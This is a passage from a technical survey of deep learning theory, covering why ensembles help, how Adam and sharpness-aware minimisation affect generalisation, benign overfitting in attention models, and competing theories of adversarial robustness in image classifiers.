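The random starting weights largely determine which feature a network learns, even if one of the two is consistently stronger in the data, so separately trained networks miss different features. If each of ten networks has an even chance of learning v₂, the chance that none of them does is about one in a thousand. On an image containing only v₂, the networks that learned it respond strongly and the others weakly, so averaging their outputs gives the correct class. By the theorem, the error of such an ensemble is no more than 0.1% of the share of single-view images.

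Allen-Zhu and Li compared this account with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The second network in the table is much wider than the first.

| Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Average of ten separately trained networks | 76.9% | 84.7% |
| Sum of several networks, trained together | 68.9% | 81.8% |
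| One network trained to match the ensemble's outputs | 73.7% | 83.8% |
| One network trained to match another single network | 73.1% | 83.6% |

Summing several networks and training them jointly gives almost no gain over a single network, despite using several times as many weights, so size does not explain the ensemble's advantage. The multi-view theory explains it, because a jointly trained sum, like a single network, stops learning once it fits the labels. In another test, new networks received only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained network. For one architecture, single-network accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.9%, while ensemble accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.2%. This is the expected result if many different parts of the representation are each enough to identify the class. Ensembles gave no benefit on artificial Gaussian-like data, which lacks this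 structure.

The fourth row of the table shows that a single network can learn more features than it normally does. Distillation trains a network to match another's outputs, in this case the ensemble's. A class 1 image may contain a faint trace of v₃, such as a headlight that looks a little like a cat's eye. The ensemble then gives class 2 a small score, which a network can match only if it has learned v₃. In theory, distillation should recover nearly all of the ensemble's advantage. In the experiments it recovered about 40% for ResNet-34 and 70% for the wider network, so missing features probably don't explain the whole advantage.

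### Adam and other optimisers

Practitioners often replace plain gradient descent with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Weights with small gradients then move about as far as weights with large ones. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2021) showed in *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* that this can reverse the outcome of training.

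In their data, the signal has one non-zero entry, and the noise patch has many small non-zero entries in random positions. Suppose the signal entry is 1 and a noise patch has 100 entries of ±0.05. A gradient descent step raises each inner product in proportion to the patch's squared length, which is 1 for the signal and 0.25 for the noise. Adam moves every relevant weight by about η, so the signal's inner product rises by about η and the noise's by about 100 × 0.05 × η, or 5η. Adam also removes the signal's advantage of appearing in every image, because a weight with a small gradient from one image moves as far as a weight with a large gradient from all of them.

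Gradient descent and Adam both reach zero training error, but gradient descent has almost no test error, while Adam's is at least about one half. Adam fails partly because each noise patch contains a faint copy of the signal with its sign reversed, so a network that fits the noise patches learns the reversed signal. Zou and colleagues call this an extreme case. They also prove that the difference disappears for convex problems with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because these problems have only one solution.

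Their theorem covers Adam with the whole training set in every step, which is not how it is normally used. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, analysed nearly the same data with smaller batches. The failure persists when each batch contains a fixed fraction of the training set, but the test error is close to zero when the batches are small enough. The signal appears in every batch, while a given noise patch appears in only one batch per pass through the data. Between appearances, the noise patch's contribution to Adam's running averages decays, and weight decay erases what the filter had learned from it.

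Tang and colleagues trained two standard image networks on CIFAR-10 and found that test error rose sharply once the batch size passed a certain point. But they acknowledge that some modern vision networks do well with large batches, contrary to their prediction. The 2021 result is therefore best read as evidence that large batches can hurt on a particular kind of data, not as a general conclusion about Adam.

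With other data, Adam can do better than gradient descent. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares them on Gaussian clusters where the best boundary between the classes is curved. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while Adam learns more varied features, gets closer to the best possible boundary, and has higher test accuracy. Which optimiser does better depends on whether the extra patterns Adam learns are noise or useful features.

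Muon is an optimiser that evens out its updates across the directions of a weight matrix. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that features learned with Muon held up better on corrupted images and text than those learned with Adam or gradient descent, and transferred better to new tasks. They also prove that, for data whose features have several components, Muon separates the classes by a larger margin and spreads what it learns over more directions. The results on corrupted data are not evidence of adversarial robustness, because no adversary chose the corruptions.

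### Perturbing the weights during training

Sharpness-aware minimisation resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights instead of the image. Each step moves the weights a short distance τ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, compared the two methods on a ReLU network with some wrong labels. Each image has P patches, one holding the signal and the others holding copies of the same noise vector. Ordinary small-batch training has the same kind of threshold as in Kou and colleagues' theorem, with n‖μ‖⁴ compared against dP⁴σ_p⁴. So for a fixed number of images, the required signal length grows as the fourth root of the dimension d. If training starts with sharpness-aware steps and finishes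 with ordinary ones, the signal only needs to be longer than about Pσ_p, with almost no dependence on d.

The improvement comes from switching off the filters' responses to noise. When a filter responds to the noise in a training image of its own class, the perturbation raises the loss by weakening that response. With the right τ, it makes the filter's inner product with the noise negative. The ReLU's slope is then zero, so the filter learns nothing from that noise patch in this step. The noise coefficients stay below a constant while the signal coefficient grows to constant size. The theorem requires τ to match the scale of the noise, and a practitioner would have to find that τ by trial and error.

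### Attention

Vision transformers use attention, which computes a weight for each image patch and then takes a weighted average. In *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed a small transformer on images with one signal patch and several noise patches. The transformer fits the training data in every case, but its test loss is close to zero if N·SNR² is above a constant and stays high if N·SNR² is below a constant, where N is the number of training images and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. More attention to the signal helps the rest of the network learn it, which in turn strengthens the gradient towards attending to it.

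With an SNR of 0.2, ignoring constants, this condition requires 25 images, compared with 125 for a convolutional network with q = 3. Jiang and colleagues present this as an advantage of transformers, but the comparison with plain ReLU networks is less clear. In the earlier example with 20 images, N·SNR² is 0.2, which suggests that the transformer would fail, although the ReLU network should classify well. But the attention theorem concerns test loss, which would also be high for the ReLU network.

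The N·SNR² condition also appears in later work. In *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) derive it when some training labels are wrong and the output layer is trainable. Their bound on test error approaches the rate of wrong labels. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the condition for adversarial training, together with a limit on the perturbation radius.

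A model with attention can also learn without fitting wrong labels. *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024) describes a model that, when the signal is strong enough, attends to the relevant patch even in mislabelled images, and so never fits their labels. When the signal is weaker, the model fits these labels without harming test accuracy, but when the noise is strong, fitting them lowers test accuracy.

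### What the results have in common

In all these settings, the signal recurs across images, which helps the network learn it, but the size of this advantage varies. Wrong labels cancel part of the advantage, and large-batch Adam largely removes it, while smaller batches restore it. A class's second feature also recurs, but most of the images that contain it stop contributing to the gradient once the network has learned the first. Gradient descent responds only to errors on the training labels, so little drives it to learn a useful feature once other patterns have removed those errors.

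## How clean training builds fragile feature components and adversarial training removes them

A network that has learned the right features can still misclassify an image after a tiny change. In *Feature Purification* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this fragility to clean training, during which each filter learns a useful feature but also picks up a very small amount of every other feature. They call these small amounts a dense mixture. The mixture hardly affects the output on ordinary images, but an adversary can make a small change that activates all its parts at once. In their account, adversarial training mainly removes the dense mixtures and leaves the learned features in place, a process they call feature purification.

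### Images as sums of a few features

The theory replaces the patch model with a sparse coding model, in which each image is a sum of a few features from a long list:

x = Mz + ξ.

Here, x is an image of d numbers and ξ is random noise. The features are the d columns of the matrix M, written M₁ to M_d. Each has length 1, and they are perpendicular to each other. The vector z gives the amount of each feature in the image. On average, about k of its entries are non-zero, where k is much smaller than d. Each non-zero entry has a size between 1/√k and 1 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The entries of z are independent of each other.

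The label is y = sign(⟨w*, z⟩), where w* is a fixed vector whose entries all have similar sizes. Every feature in the image therefore shifts the weighted sum toward one class or the other, whereas in the patch model a single signal vector determines the class.

The examples below use d = 10,000 and k = d^0.36, which is about 27.5. For simplicity, suppose every non-zero entry of z is ±1/√k, or ±0.19, and every entry of w* is ±1. Each feature then appears in about one in 364 images. The weighted vote ⟨w*, z⟩ adds about 27 terms of size 0.19 with random signs, so its typical size is 1.

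### Why a threshold helps

A linear classifier can solve this task. Apart from noise, an image's inner product with M_j is z_j, so its inner product with the label direction Mw* is the weighted vote, whose sign is the correct label.

This classifier is fragile. Suppose an adversary shifts every feature by 0.0001 in the direction that favours the wrong class. The 10,000 shifts change the vote by a total of 1, which is enough to flip the classification of a typical image. The perturbation's length is only 0.01, compared with about 1 for the image without its noise. Nearly all of the change in the vote comes from features that are absent from the image and should not affect its classification.

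A ReLU with a threshold can ignore the absent features. Allen-Zhu and Li study a two-layer network of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b) − ReLU(−⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b)],

where b is the threshold. They also smooth the ReLU slightly by adding random noise before it. Each neuron gives zero if its inner product with the image lies between −b and b. Outside that range, it passes on the inner product, reduced in size by b.

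Suppose each feature has one neuron with weights ±M_j, where the sign matches that feature's vote, and b is 0.095, half the size of a present feature. Each neuron then outputs 0.095 when its feature is present and zero when it is absent. The network's output is half the weighted vote, so it classifies every noiseless image correctly. Random noise has little effect, because even noise with the same norm as the rest of the image adds only about 0.01 to each inner product.

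Now no perturbation shorter than 0.095 can push an absent feature over the threshold, so below that length an adversary can only use the 27 or so features that are present. Spreading a perturbation of length τ evenly over these changes the output by about √k·τ, or 5.2τ. The typical output is 0.5, so the adversary needs a length of about 0.095 to cancel it, almost ten times the length needed against the linear classifier.

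A linear classifier generally fails at perturbation lengths of about 1/√d, while a network with clean filters and thresholds can withstand lengths up to about 1/√k. A robust network therefore exists with the same architecture as the one that clean training produces, so robustness depends on whether gradient descent finds it.

### What clean training does to a filter

Allen-Zhu and Li start the filters from small random Gaussian weights, so each filter has a small random inner product with every feature. Among 10,000 features, the largest of these inner products is typically about four times the usual size. The threshold is high enough that the neuron responds mainly to images containing the features it happens to be most aligned with. In many neurons, a single feature dominates in this way, and because the network has more neurons than features, every feature dominates some neurons.

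Gradient descent then strengthens the winning feature, much as it strengthens a filter's early response to the signal in the patch model. As the filters grow, a fixed threshold would soon be too low to screen out the other features, so the threshold rises during training.

The dense mixture comes from the same updates. Each image that activates the neuron adds a multiple of y·x to the filter, so it contributes all of its features, not just the winning one. Most of this contribution is random and averages out over many images, but part of it remains because every feature is slightly correlated with the label. A feature that counts toward class +1 appears with a positive sign somewhat more often in class +1 images than in class −1 images, so multiplying by y gives it a positive average. A feature that counts toward class −1 gets a negative average.

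The size of this leftover follows from counting. The winning feature is present in all the images that switch the neuron on, while any other feature is present in only a share k/d of them. When present, both are equally correlated with the label. The filter therefore gains about k/d as much of each other feature as it gains of the winner. After clean training, a neuron that has learned feature j has weights of the form

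w = Θ(1)·M_j + Σ_{j′≠j} Θ(k/d)·M_{j′}.

Θ(1) means a size that stays between two positive constants as d grows, and Θ(k/d) means a size within constant factors of k/d. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) describes the first term of this formula as the robust part of what clean training learns. It describes k as the number of image classes, but in the sparse coding model k is the number of features in an image.

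More training does not fix the problem. The average update always points partly along the label direction Mw*, because moving that way helps on clean images. More data would not help either, because the mixture comes from the average over all images, not from chance patterns in a particular training set. Noise memorisation, by contrast, matters less as the training set grows.

### How a negligible component becomes a weakness

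In the running example, k/d is about 0.003, so a filter contains each of the other 9,999 features at 0.3% of the strength of its own. On a clean image, this mixture of other features adds very little to the neuron's input. The 27 or so features present each contribute 0.19 × 0.003 with a random sign, for a total of typically about 0.003, compared with 0.19 from the neuron's own feature when it is present. The mixture adds no more under a random perturbation than on a clean image, because the perturbation's overlaps with the thousands of features in the mixture mostly cancel.

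The mixture as a whole is much larger than any of its parts, with a length of about (k/d)·√d = k/√d, or 0.28 in the example. A perturbation along it therefore changes the neuron's inner product by 0.28 per unit of length, a hundred times as much as a clean image or random perturbation of the same length does.

A neuron's response to the mixture, 0.28 per unit of length, is still less than its response to its own feature, which is 1. But the mixtures in different neurons all point along Mw*, so one perturbation in that direction moves every active neuron by the full 0.28 per unit of length, while an adversary who attacks the features separately must divide the perturbation among them. With about 27.5 neurons active, the output changes by about 27.5 × 0.28 = 7.6 per unit of length, compared with 5.2 for an attack on the present features.

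The table compares the perturbation lengths that overturn a typical output in the simplified example.

| Classifier | Length needed | With d = 10,000 and k = 27.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1/√d | 0.01 |
| Thresholds, filters with dense mixtures | √d/(2k²) | 0.066 |
| Thresholds, filters without mixtures | 1/(2√k) | 0.095 |

The theorem on clean training makes the middle row precise for large d. With a training set of size polynomial in d, the network's clean accuracy approaches 100% as d grows. But its robust accuracy approaches zero for perturbations somewhat longer than √d/k², so an adversary can make it misclassify almost every image by adding a short vector, even though the network has learned the correct features.

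The last two rows differ by a small factor, √d/k^1.5, which falls below 1 only when k is greater than d^(1/3). With fewer features per image, attacking the present features directly takes a smaller perturbation than attacking the mixture, so removing the mixture would gain little. The proof of a gap between clean and adversarial training covers values of k between d^0.3334 and d^0.3999, or about 22 to 40 features present at once out of 10,000.

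Even inside this range, the gap grows very slowly with d. At k = d^0.36, the two lengths differ by a factor of d^0.04, so a tenfold difference would require d to be about 10²⁵. At the upper end of the range, d would still need to be about ten billion. The theorem proves that the two kinds of training separate as dimension increases, but it does not predict a large separation in an image network of ordinary size.

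### Why attacks transfer

Dense mixtures may explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one that started from different random weights.

The random start determines which neuron learns which feature, so neuron 5 may learn feature 812 in one network and feature 3,077 in the other. This choice affects the mixture only by changing which single feature it leaves out. In both networks the mixture points along Mw*, which is determined by the images and their labels. The mixtures that a perturbation exploits in the first network are therefore nearly the same in the second.

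The same reasoning applies to networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data. It also implies that the attack works on a linear classifier, whose weights are the label direction.

This model somewhat overstates how well one attack works across images: one fixed perturbation per class works on nearly every image, whereas attacks on real networks depend a good deal on the image. A deep network computes more complicated functions than a sum of thresholded features, and different images may expose different mixtures of features, but the two-layer theory does not describe how.

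The mixture could also be classified as a non-robust feature by the usual definition, because its direction, Mw*, predicts the label perfectly on clean images and an adversary can easily reverse it. Allen-Zhu and Li instead treat it as something that contaminates a good feature. In the running example, the mixtures supply roughly 15% of the network's output on a clean image, so they play a small part in how it classifies.

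The disagreement with accounts based on non-robust features is therefore partly about terminology, but the accounts also differ on where the fragility is. In the sparse coding model, a single neuron contains both robust and non-robust components but is mostly robust. In the rival patch account, networks rely on separate weak features, which adversarial training replaces with strong ones.

### What adversarial training changes

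The analysis of adversarial training starts from the clean-trained network. At each training step, the fast gradient method perturbs every training image by taking one step of length τ along the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This attack is the l2 counterpart of the fast gradient sign method.

At first, the attack points mostly along the mixtures. The gradient with respect to the image is a sum of the filters of all active neurons. The filters' main features are perpendicular to each other, so their sum has a length of only √k, or 5.2. The mixtures all point the same way, and their sum has a length of 7.6. About 80% of the perturbation's length lies along Mw*, with a sign that favours the wrong class.

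For a rough calculation, suppose τ is 0.08. When a neuron is active, a clean image of class y has an average component of about 0.008 along y times the label direction, and this small positive average built the mixture. The attack adds a component of about −0.066. The total is now negative, so each update removes some of the mixture from the filter.

The neuron's main feature survives adversarial training because the perturbation can barely change it. The part of the perturbation along Mw* is spread over all 10,000 features and changes each by less than 0.001. The rest falls on the features present in the image and changes each of those by about 0.009, compared with their size of 0.19, so the filter still receives nearly the full feature with its original label.

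As the mixtures shrink, a smaller part of the attack points along them. By the same rough arithmetic, with every image counted equally, the removal stops when the attack's component along the mixture has fallen from 0.066 to 0.008 and the mixture has about 7% of its original length. The attack now has to work mostly through the features that are present, and it is a sparse combination of features instead of a dense one.

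The theorem says that after this second phase of training:

- every filter is still close to its clean-trained weights, with a relative change that approaches zero as d grows;
- robust error also approaches zero, for every perturbation up to a radius slightly below 1/√k.

In the example, removing the whole mixture subtracts a vector of length 0.28 from a filter of length slightly above 1. The old and new filters have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. This small change raises a network's robust accuracy from almost zero to almost perfect, because the changes in all the neurons point the same way.

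In the theorem, training against a one-step attack gives robustness against every attack of the same size, because the guarantee depends on the final weights rather than on the attacks used in training. Once the filters are nearly pure, the threshold argument limits the effect of any short perturbation, however an adversary finds it. By contrast, Mądry and colleagues' one-step training gave no resistance to PGD. A deep network has other ways to lower its loss on one-step attacks, so the theorem shows that one-step training can work but does not show that practitioners can rely on it.

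### Attacks that change every pixel a little

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove a version for l-infinity perturbations. This version needs an extra condition on M. Without it, a feature could be spread over so many pixels that tiny changes to all of them would add up to a large change in the feature.

The simplest case that meets the condition has one pixel per feature, so an adversary can shift all 10,000 features by the full radius ε at once. This changes a linear classifier's output by 10,000ε, so a radius of 0.0001 is enough to change how it classifies a typical image.

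In the clean-trained network, the shift moves each active neuron by about kε through its mixture. With k neurons active, the output changes by k²ε, or 758ε, so a typical output of 0.5 changes sign at a radius of about 0.0007. Without mixtures, only the present features matter and the output changes by kε, so changing the sign requires a radius of about 0.018.

By this rough estimate, purification multiplies the l-infinity radius by k, or about 27, but the l2 radius by less than 1.5. An adversary can shift thousands of absent features without increasing the perturbation's l-infinity norm, so a component that responds to all of them does more harm. The calculation leaves out the theorem's constants and small powers of d, but it suggests that dense mixtures matter most for l-infinity perturbations, the kind researchers test most often.

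### Models that cannot be purified

Adversarial training works here only because the network can represent a robust solution. A lower bound in *Feature Purification* shows that linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and this network's neural tangent kernel all fail against perturbations of a radius that the adversarially trained network resists. The bound holds however these simpler models are trained, so the limitation lies in the functions they can represent.

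The table's first row gives this calculation for linear classifiers. They have no threshold, so they cannot respond to a shift of 0.19 in one feature without also responding to shifts of 0.0001 in thousands of others. Low-degree polynomials have a similar difficulty because they bend too gradually to stay almost flat near zero and then follow both the weakest present features, of size 1/√k, and the strongest, of size 1.

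The neural tangent kernel contains ReLUs, but their filters stay at their random initial values. Each random filter overlaps slightly with all the features, so whether it crosses its threshold depends on a mix of them, and the threshold cannot screen out any one feature that is absent. A threshold helps only after the filter has turned towards one feature.

This is one of the clearer cases where feature learning does something that lazy training provably cannot. The lower bound for lazy training concerns kernels built from random filters. It doesn't cover the adversarial phase, which moves the weights only slightly, as lazy training does, but starts from filters that clean training has already turned towards the features.

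### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same pattern in deep networks trained on CIFAR-10. They compared each neuron's weights at three points: at the random start, after clean training, and after adversarial training that began from the clean-trained network. Their measure was the absolute value of the cosine similarity,

|⟨u, v⟩| / (‖u‖·‖v‖),

which is 1 for two filters along the same line and 0 for perpendicular ones.

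Clean training moved the filters so far from their random starting directions that little correlation remained. Adversarial training then changed them much less, and most filters stayed strongly correlated with their clean-trained versions. In pictures of the first-layer filters of AlexNet, an early deep image network, adversarial training removed some of the noise but kept recognisable patterns such as edges and colour contrasts.

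A moderate change in the weights greatly increased robustness. After clean training, a ResNet-34 had more than 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. After adversarial training, it had more than 65% clean accuracy and more than 42% robust accuracy.

These correlations fit the theory, but they also have another possible explanation. Adversarial training that starts from a trained network tends to stay close to it, whatever it does to the features, because gradient descent stops moving once the loss is low. A network trained adversarially from a random start might learn different filters. High cosine similarity is also weak evidence that two filters function alike. Under the theory, a filter with a similarity of 0.96 to the original can differ in exactly the part that determines whether an attack succeeds. The measurement supports the claim that most of each filter survives, but it is much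 weaker evidence that the part that changed was a dense mixture.

The perturbations allow a more direct test of that point. If dense mixtures make clean-trained networks fragile, attacks on those networks should combine very many features, while attacks on purified networks should combine few. The researchers measured how well a small number of learned features could reconstruct images and perturbations. A small number was enough for images, but not for perturbations made against the clean-trained network. Perturbations made against the adversarially trained network were sparser.

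This agrees with the common observation that attacks on ordinary networks look like static, while attacks on robust networks often contain visible shapes. Other theories could also explain this difference. For example, if adversarial training replaced the network's features with a smaller set of strong ones, attacks would have to use those features and would look more structured.

Version 4 of the paper adds a test of whether low-rank changes to the weights can make a clean-trained network robust. In the theory, adversarial training subtracts a multiple of the same vector, Mw*, from every filter. If the filters are the rows of a matrix, this change has rank one. A real network with ten classes and many layers would need more than one direction per layer, but perhaps not many. In the test, adversarial training could change the clean-trained weights only by adding low-rank matrices, and the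 network still became much more robust.

This result fits the removal of a shared component well. Replacing the features with an unrelated set is a less likely explanation, because it would normally require changes in many directions. But a low-rank change can also strengthen some existing features and weaken others, which could make a network robust without purifying any single filter.

### The assumptions that matter most

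The proof starts adversarial attacks only after clean training, when each neuron has already learned its feature. Adversarial training then has almost nothing left to do but purify those features. The proof does not cover adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues introduced it, with attacks from the first step. Attacks on a network with random filters would perturb inputs in other directions, and the theorem does not establish which features the network would then learn.

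Gradient descent does not learn the thresholds. Allen-Zhu and Li raise them by hand as the filters grow, so that each neuron keeps responding mainly to its own feature. The robust solution depends on thresholds roughly half the size of a present feature, and an ordinary network would have to find suitable values during training. The output layer's weights are also fixed, and the network has only two layers.

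The features in M are perpendicular, and there are no more of them than there are dimensions. Removing a mixture of the other features from a filter therefore doesn't weaken its response to its own feature. If a network had to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, some of them would have to overlap, and adversarial training could not remove all of that overlap.

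The training set is also large enough that averages over it are close to averages over all possible images. In this theory, training never favours memorisation, with or without attacks, so the theorem cannot explain why adversarially trained networks often do much better on training images than on new ones.

In the theorem, clean and robust accuracy both approach 100%. Purification removes dense mixtures that contributed little on clean images, and the remaining features are enough to determine the class. The ResNet-34, however, lost about 15 percentage points of clean accuracy, so either adversarial training removed more than dense mixtures, or the mixtures in real networks contribute more to clean accuracy than those in the theoretical model.

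## How adversarial training shifts learning from many weak features to a few strong ones

Li and Li argue instead that clean-trained networks are fragile because they learn the wrong features. Their filters respond to weak patterns that fill most of an image, and hardly respond to the few strong patterns that a small perturbation cannot erase. Adversarial training makes the filters respond mainly to the strong patterns, so the network learns different features rather than cleaner versions of the same ones.

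### Strong and weak features

Their proof uses images made of P patches with d numbers each. There are k classes, and each class y has a strong feature u_y and a weak feature v_y. Every patch contains one of the two, plus Gaussian noise ξ:

- a strong patch is α·u_y + ξ;
- a weak patch is β·v_y + ξ.

All the features are perpendicular and have length 1. Each one also occupies a single coordinate of the patch, so an adversary with l-infinity radius ε can raise or lower the amount of a feature in a patch by at most ε. Two assumptions separate strong features from weak ones:

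- The strong features are much larger than the radius, and the weak ones are no larger than it: α ≫ ε ≥ β.
- Weak patches are so numerous that the sum of β^q over the weak patches is much larger than the sum of α^q over the strong ones, where q is the exponent of the activation function.

An adversary can therefore erase a weak feature but not a strong one, so Li and Li call the strong features robust and the weak ones non-robust. These labels depend on the radius, since an adversary with a radius well below β could erase neither. The noise in each patch is about as long as the weak feature, so weak patches look like noise.

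The network has two layers, with m filters for each class. A class's score is the sum of σ(⟨w, x⟩) over its filters w and all patches x, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The activation σ is a smoothed ReLU that equals z^q/(qϱ^(q−1)) for z between 0 and a threshold ϱ, and is linear with slope 1 above ϱ. The main results use q = 3.

### Two ways to fit the same images

Li and Li also simulated this model with two classes and 16 patches, one strong (size 2) and 15 weak (size 1). The radius is 1.2.

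Suppose each class has one filter and the noise is negligible. If each filter is a large multiple γ of its class's weak feature, an image of class 1 gets a score of about 15γ for class 1 and zero for class 2. If each filter is instead γ times its class's strong feature, the scores are about 2γ and zero. In both cases the training loss approaches zero as γ grows, so both networks fit the training data.

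The weak-feature network is easy to fool. In each weak patch, an adversary can subtract 1 from the feature of class 1 and add 1.2 to the feature of class 2. This changes no number by more than 1.2, but it makes the scores zero for class 1 and about 18γ for class 2. Against the strong-feature network, the adversary can only reduce the strong feature from 2 to 0.8. Li and Li conclude that this network is robust when α is much larger than ε, although they overlook one kind of attack, discussed below.

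Since both solutions reach almost zero loss, the robustness of the trained network depends on which one gradient descent finds.

### Why clean training favours the weak features

Throughout clean training, each filter of class i stays close to A·u_i + B·v_i, where A and B measure how much it has learned of the strong feature u_i and the weak feature v_i. Its components along other classes' features and along the noise stay near their small random starting values. The training set is large enough that noise memorisation stays negligible compared with feature learning.

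Gradient descent with learning rate η changes the two coefficients as follows:

- A rises by (η/k)·E[(1 − p)·Σ σ′(αA)·α], summed over the strong patches;
- B rises by (η/k)·E[(1 − p)·Σ σ′(βB)·β], summed over the weak patches.

Here E is the average over images of class i, and p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Early in training, p is close to 1/k for every image, and the inner products are small enough that the slope σ′(z) is proportional to z^(q−1). The rules then simplify to

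- growth in A ∝ A^(q−1)·Σ α^q;
- growth in B ∝ B^(q−1)·Σ β^q.

The two sums drive the growth of the coefficients. Size is raised to the power q because the slope contributes q − 1 powers and the patch contributes one more. As with signal and noise, a coefficient that is ahead grows faster and faster, so the one with the larger sum usually ends up much larger.

In the simulation, the strong feature's push is 2³ = 8 and the weak feature's push is 15 × 1³ = 15. With 100 filters per class and starting weights of standard deviation 0.01, the largest A and the largest B both start at about 0.025. Under the simplified growth rules, A has only doubled to about 0.05 by the time B reaches 1.

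The outcome depends on the activation as well as on the images. With q = 4, the strong feature would get the slightly larger push, 16 against 15.

Once the weak feature's coefficient is large, the network classifies its training images correctly, p approaches 1, and both coefficients almost stop growing. Li and Li show that each further rise of log d in the correct class's score takes roughly d times as many steps as the previous one. The strong feature therefore cannot catch up within any number of steps polynomial in d.

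Their theorem on clean training shows that, for large d, the network classifies every training image correctly and its error on new images approaches zero. It also classifies images correctly when the strong feature is missing. But an adversary can change almost every prediction by replacing the weak feature with another class's weak feature. This perturbation depends on the image and its label but not on the network's weights, so the same perturbation should fool any network trained this way. The dense mixtures in *Feature Purification* also explain why attacks transfer between networks, so transfer is not evidence for one account over the other.

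### How an attack reverses the preference

During adversarial training, Li and Li perturb every image before each weight update. Their attack takes one gradient step that lowers the correct class's score, with a step size η̃ much larger than η. If this step would change any number in a patch by more than ε, they scale down the whole perturbation of that patch.

Because the gradient points along features that the filters have already learned, the attack shrinks those features. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the early growth rules become

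- growth in A ∝ A^(q−1)·Σ α^q·(1 − min{ε/α, η̃·ΣA^q})^q;
- growth in B ∝ B^(q−1)·Σ β^q·(1 − min{ε/β, η̃·ΣB^q})^q,

where ΣA^q and ΣB^q are sums over the filters of the class. The minimum is the share of the feature that the attack removes. At first, the size of the gradient limits this share. Later, the perturbation radius does.

In the first phase, A and B are both tiny, so the attack is too small to matter. The filter learns the weak feature faster, as in clean training. As this feature grows in the filter, the attack on it strengthens until it removes the whole feature from every weak patch. The filter's response to a weak patch is then zero, and its updates from that patch stop.

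In the simulation, η̃ is 1,000 and ϱ is 1, so this happens when ΣB³ reaches about 0.001. If one filter dominates, its B is then only about 0.1, compared with roughly 1 at the end of clean training. A small B is still enough for good clean accuracy, because the model predicts the class with the highest score, however low the scores are.

In the second phase, the strong feature keeps growing because the attack cannot remove all of it. The attack on the strong patch reaches its full size when A is about 0.07. From then on, the patch contains 0.8 of its feature instead of 2, and the push on A is 8 × (1 − 1.2/2)³, or about 0.5. This is 6% of the clean push, but the weak feature's push is now zero. The network still does badly on attacked images, so training keeps increasing A.

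The table shows the pushes for several radii, assuming that the attack has reached its full size on both features.

| Perturbation radius | Push on strong feature | Push on weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean training) | 8 | 15 |
| 0.32 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

An adversary needs a radius of at least 1 to erase the weak feature, but the strong feature already has the larger push at any radius above about 0.32. At radii below 1, the weak feature keeps growing and may still dominate because of its head start. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the radius to be at least as large as the weak feature.

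The simulation, which used 100 training images and 1,000 epochs of one gradient descent step each, followed this pattern. Under clean training, the weak features dominated throughout. Under adversarial training, the network first learned mainly weak features and reached perfect clean accuracy with zero robust accuracy. Near epoch 150, the weak features began growing more slowly, and the strong features and robust accuracy began to rise.

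The first phase depends on the choice of attack. In the attack the proof covers, the perturbation starts small because its size is proportional to the gradient, which is tiny when the filters are tiny. The fast gradient sign method and the usual form of PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so they can perturb an image by the full radius from the first step. The proof doesn't cover these attacks, and Li and Li list deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD as future work.

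### An attack that inserts strong features

The theorem on adversarial training guarantees that, for large d, the network learns the strong features and its error approaches zero under every perturbation within the radius. The account of how A and B grow is better supported than this guarantee.

In the simulation, no classifier can be robust at a radius of 1.2. Apart from a little noise, corresponding numbers in two images from different classes differ by at most 2, so the image halfway between them is within 1.2 of both. Whichever class a network assigns to the halfway image is wrong for one of the two originals. True robust accuracy therefore can't be much above 50%. Li and Li measured robust accuracy with PGD, so any score well above 50% would mean that PGD had missed successful perturbations.

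The theorem assumes that α is much larger than ε, which rules out this overlap between classes, but an adversary can still do damage by perturbing many patches at once. Suppose α = 10, β = 1 and ε = 1.2. With q = 3, the weak features dominate under clean training only if there are more than 1,000 weak patches for each strong one. An adversary can add 1.2 of another class's strong feature to every one of those weak patches. Once the filters are in the linear part of the activation, this raises the wrong class's score by more than 1,200 times A, while the correct class's strong patch contributes at most about 10 times A to its score.

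The robustness proof treats the number of patches as a constant and ignores it, but the assumption about weak patches requires that number to grow at least as fast as (α/β)³. The guarantee therefore seems to need a weaker adversary, one who can shrink or reverse the features in a patch but cannot insert new ones. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, use such a restriction for the training attack in a related patch model, where the adversary may change the signal patch only, and only along the signal's direction.

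This problem does not affect the two-phase dynamics, because the attack in those dynamics only lowers the correct class's score and never inserts another class's feature. For the same reason, training against this attack does not make the network resistant to inserted features.

### Measurements on three image datasets

Strong and weak features are not labelled in real photographs, so Li and Li used trained networks to separate them, with a method similar to Ilyas and colleagues' from 2019. For each image, they searched for a new image that produced nearly the same values as the original in the representation layer of a clean-trained network. They treated these new images as containing only non-robust features. They then repeated the search with an adversarially trained network and treated the resulting images as containing only robust features.

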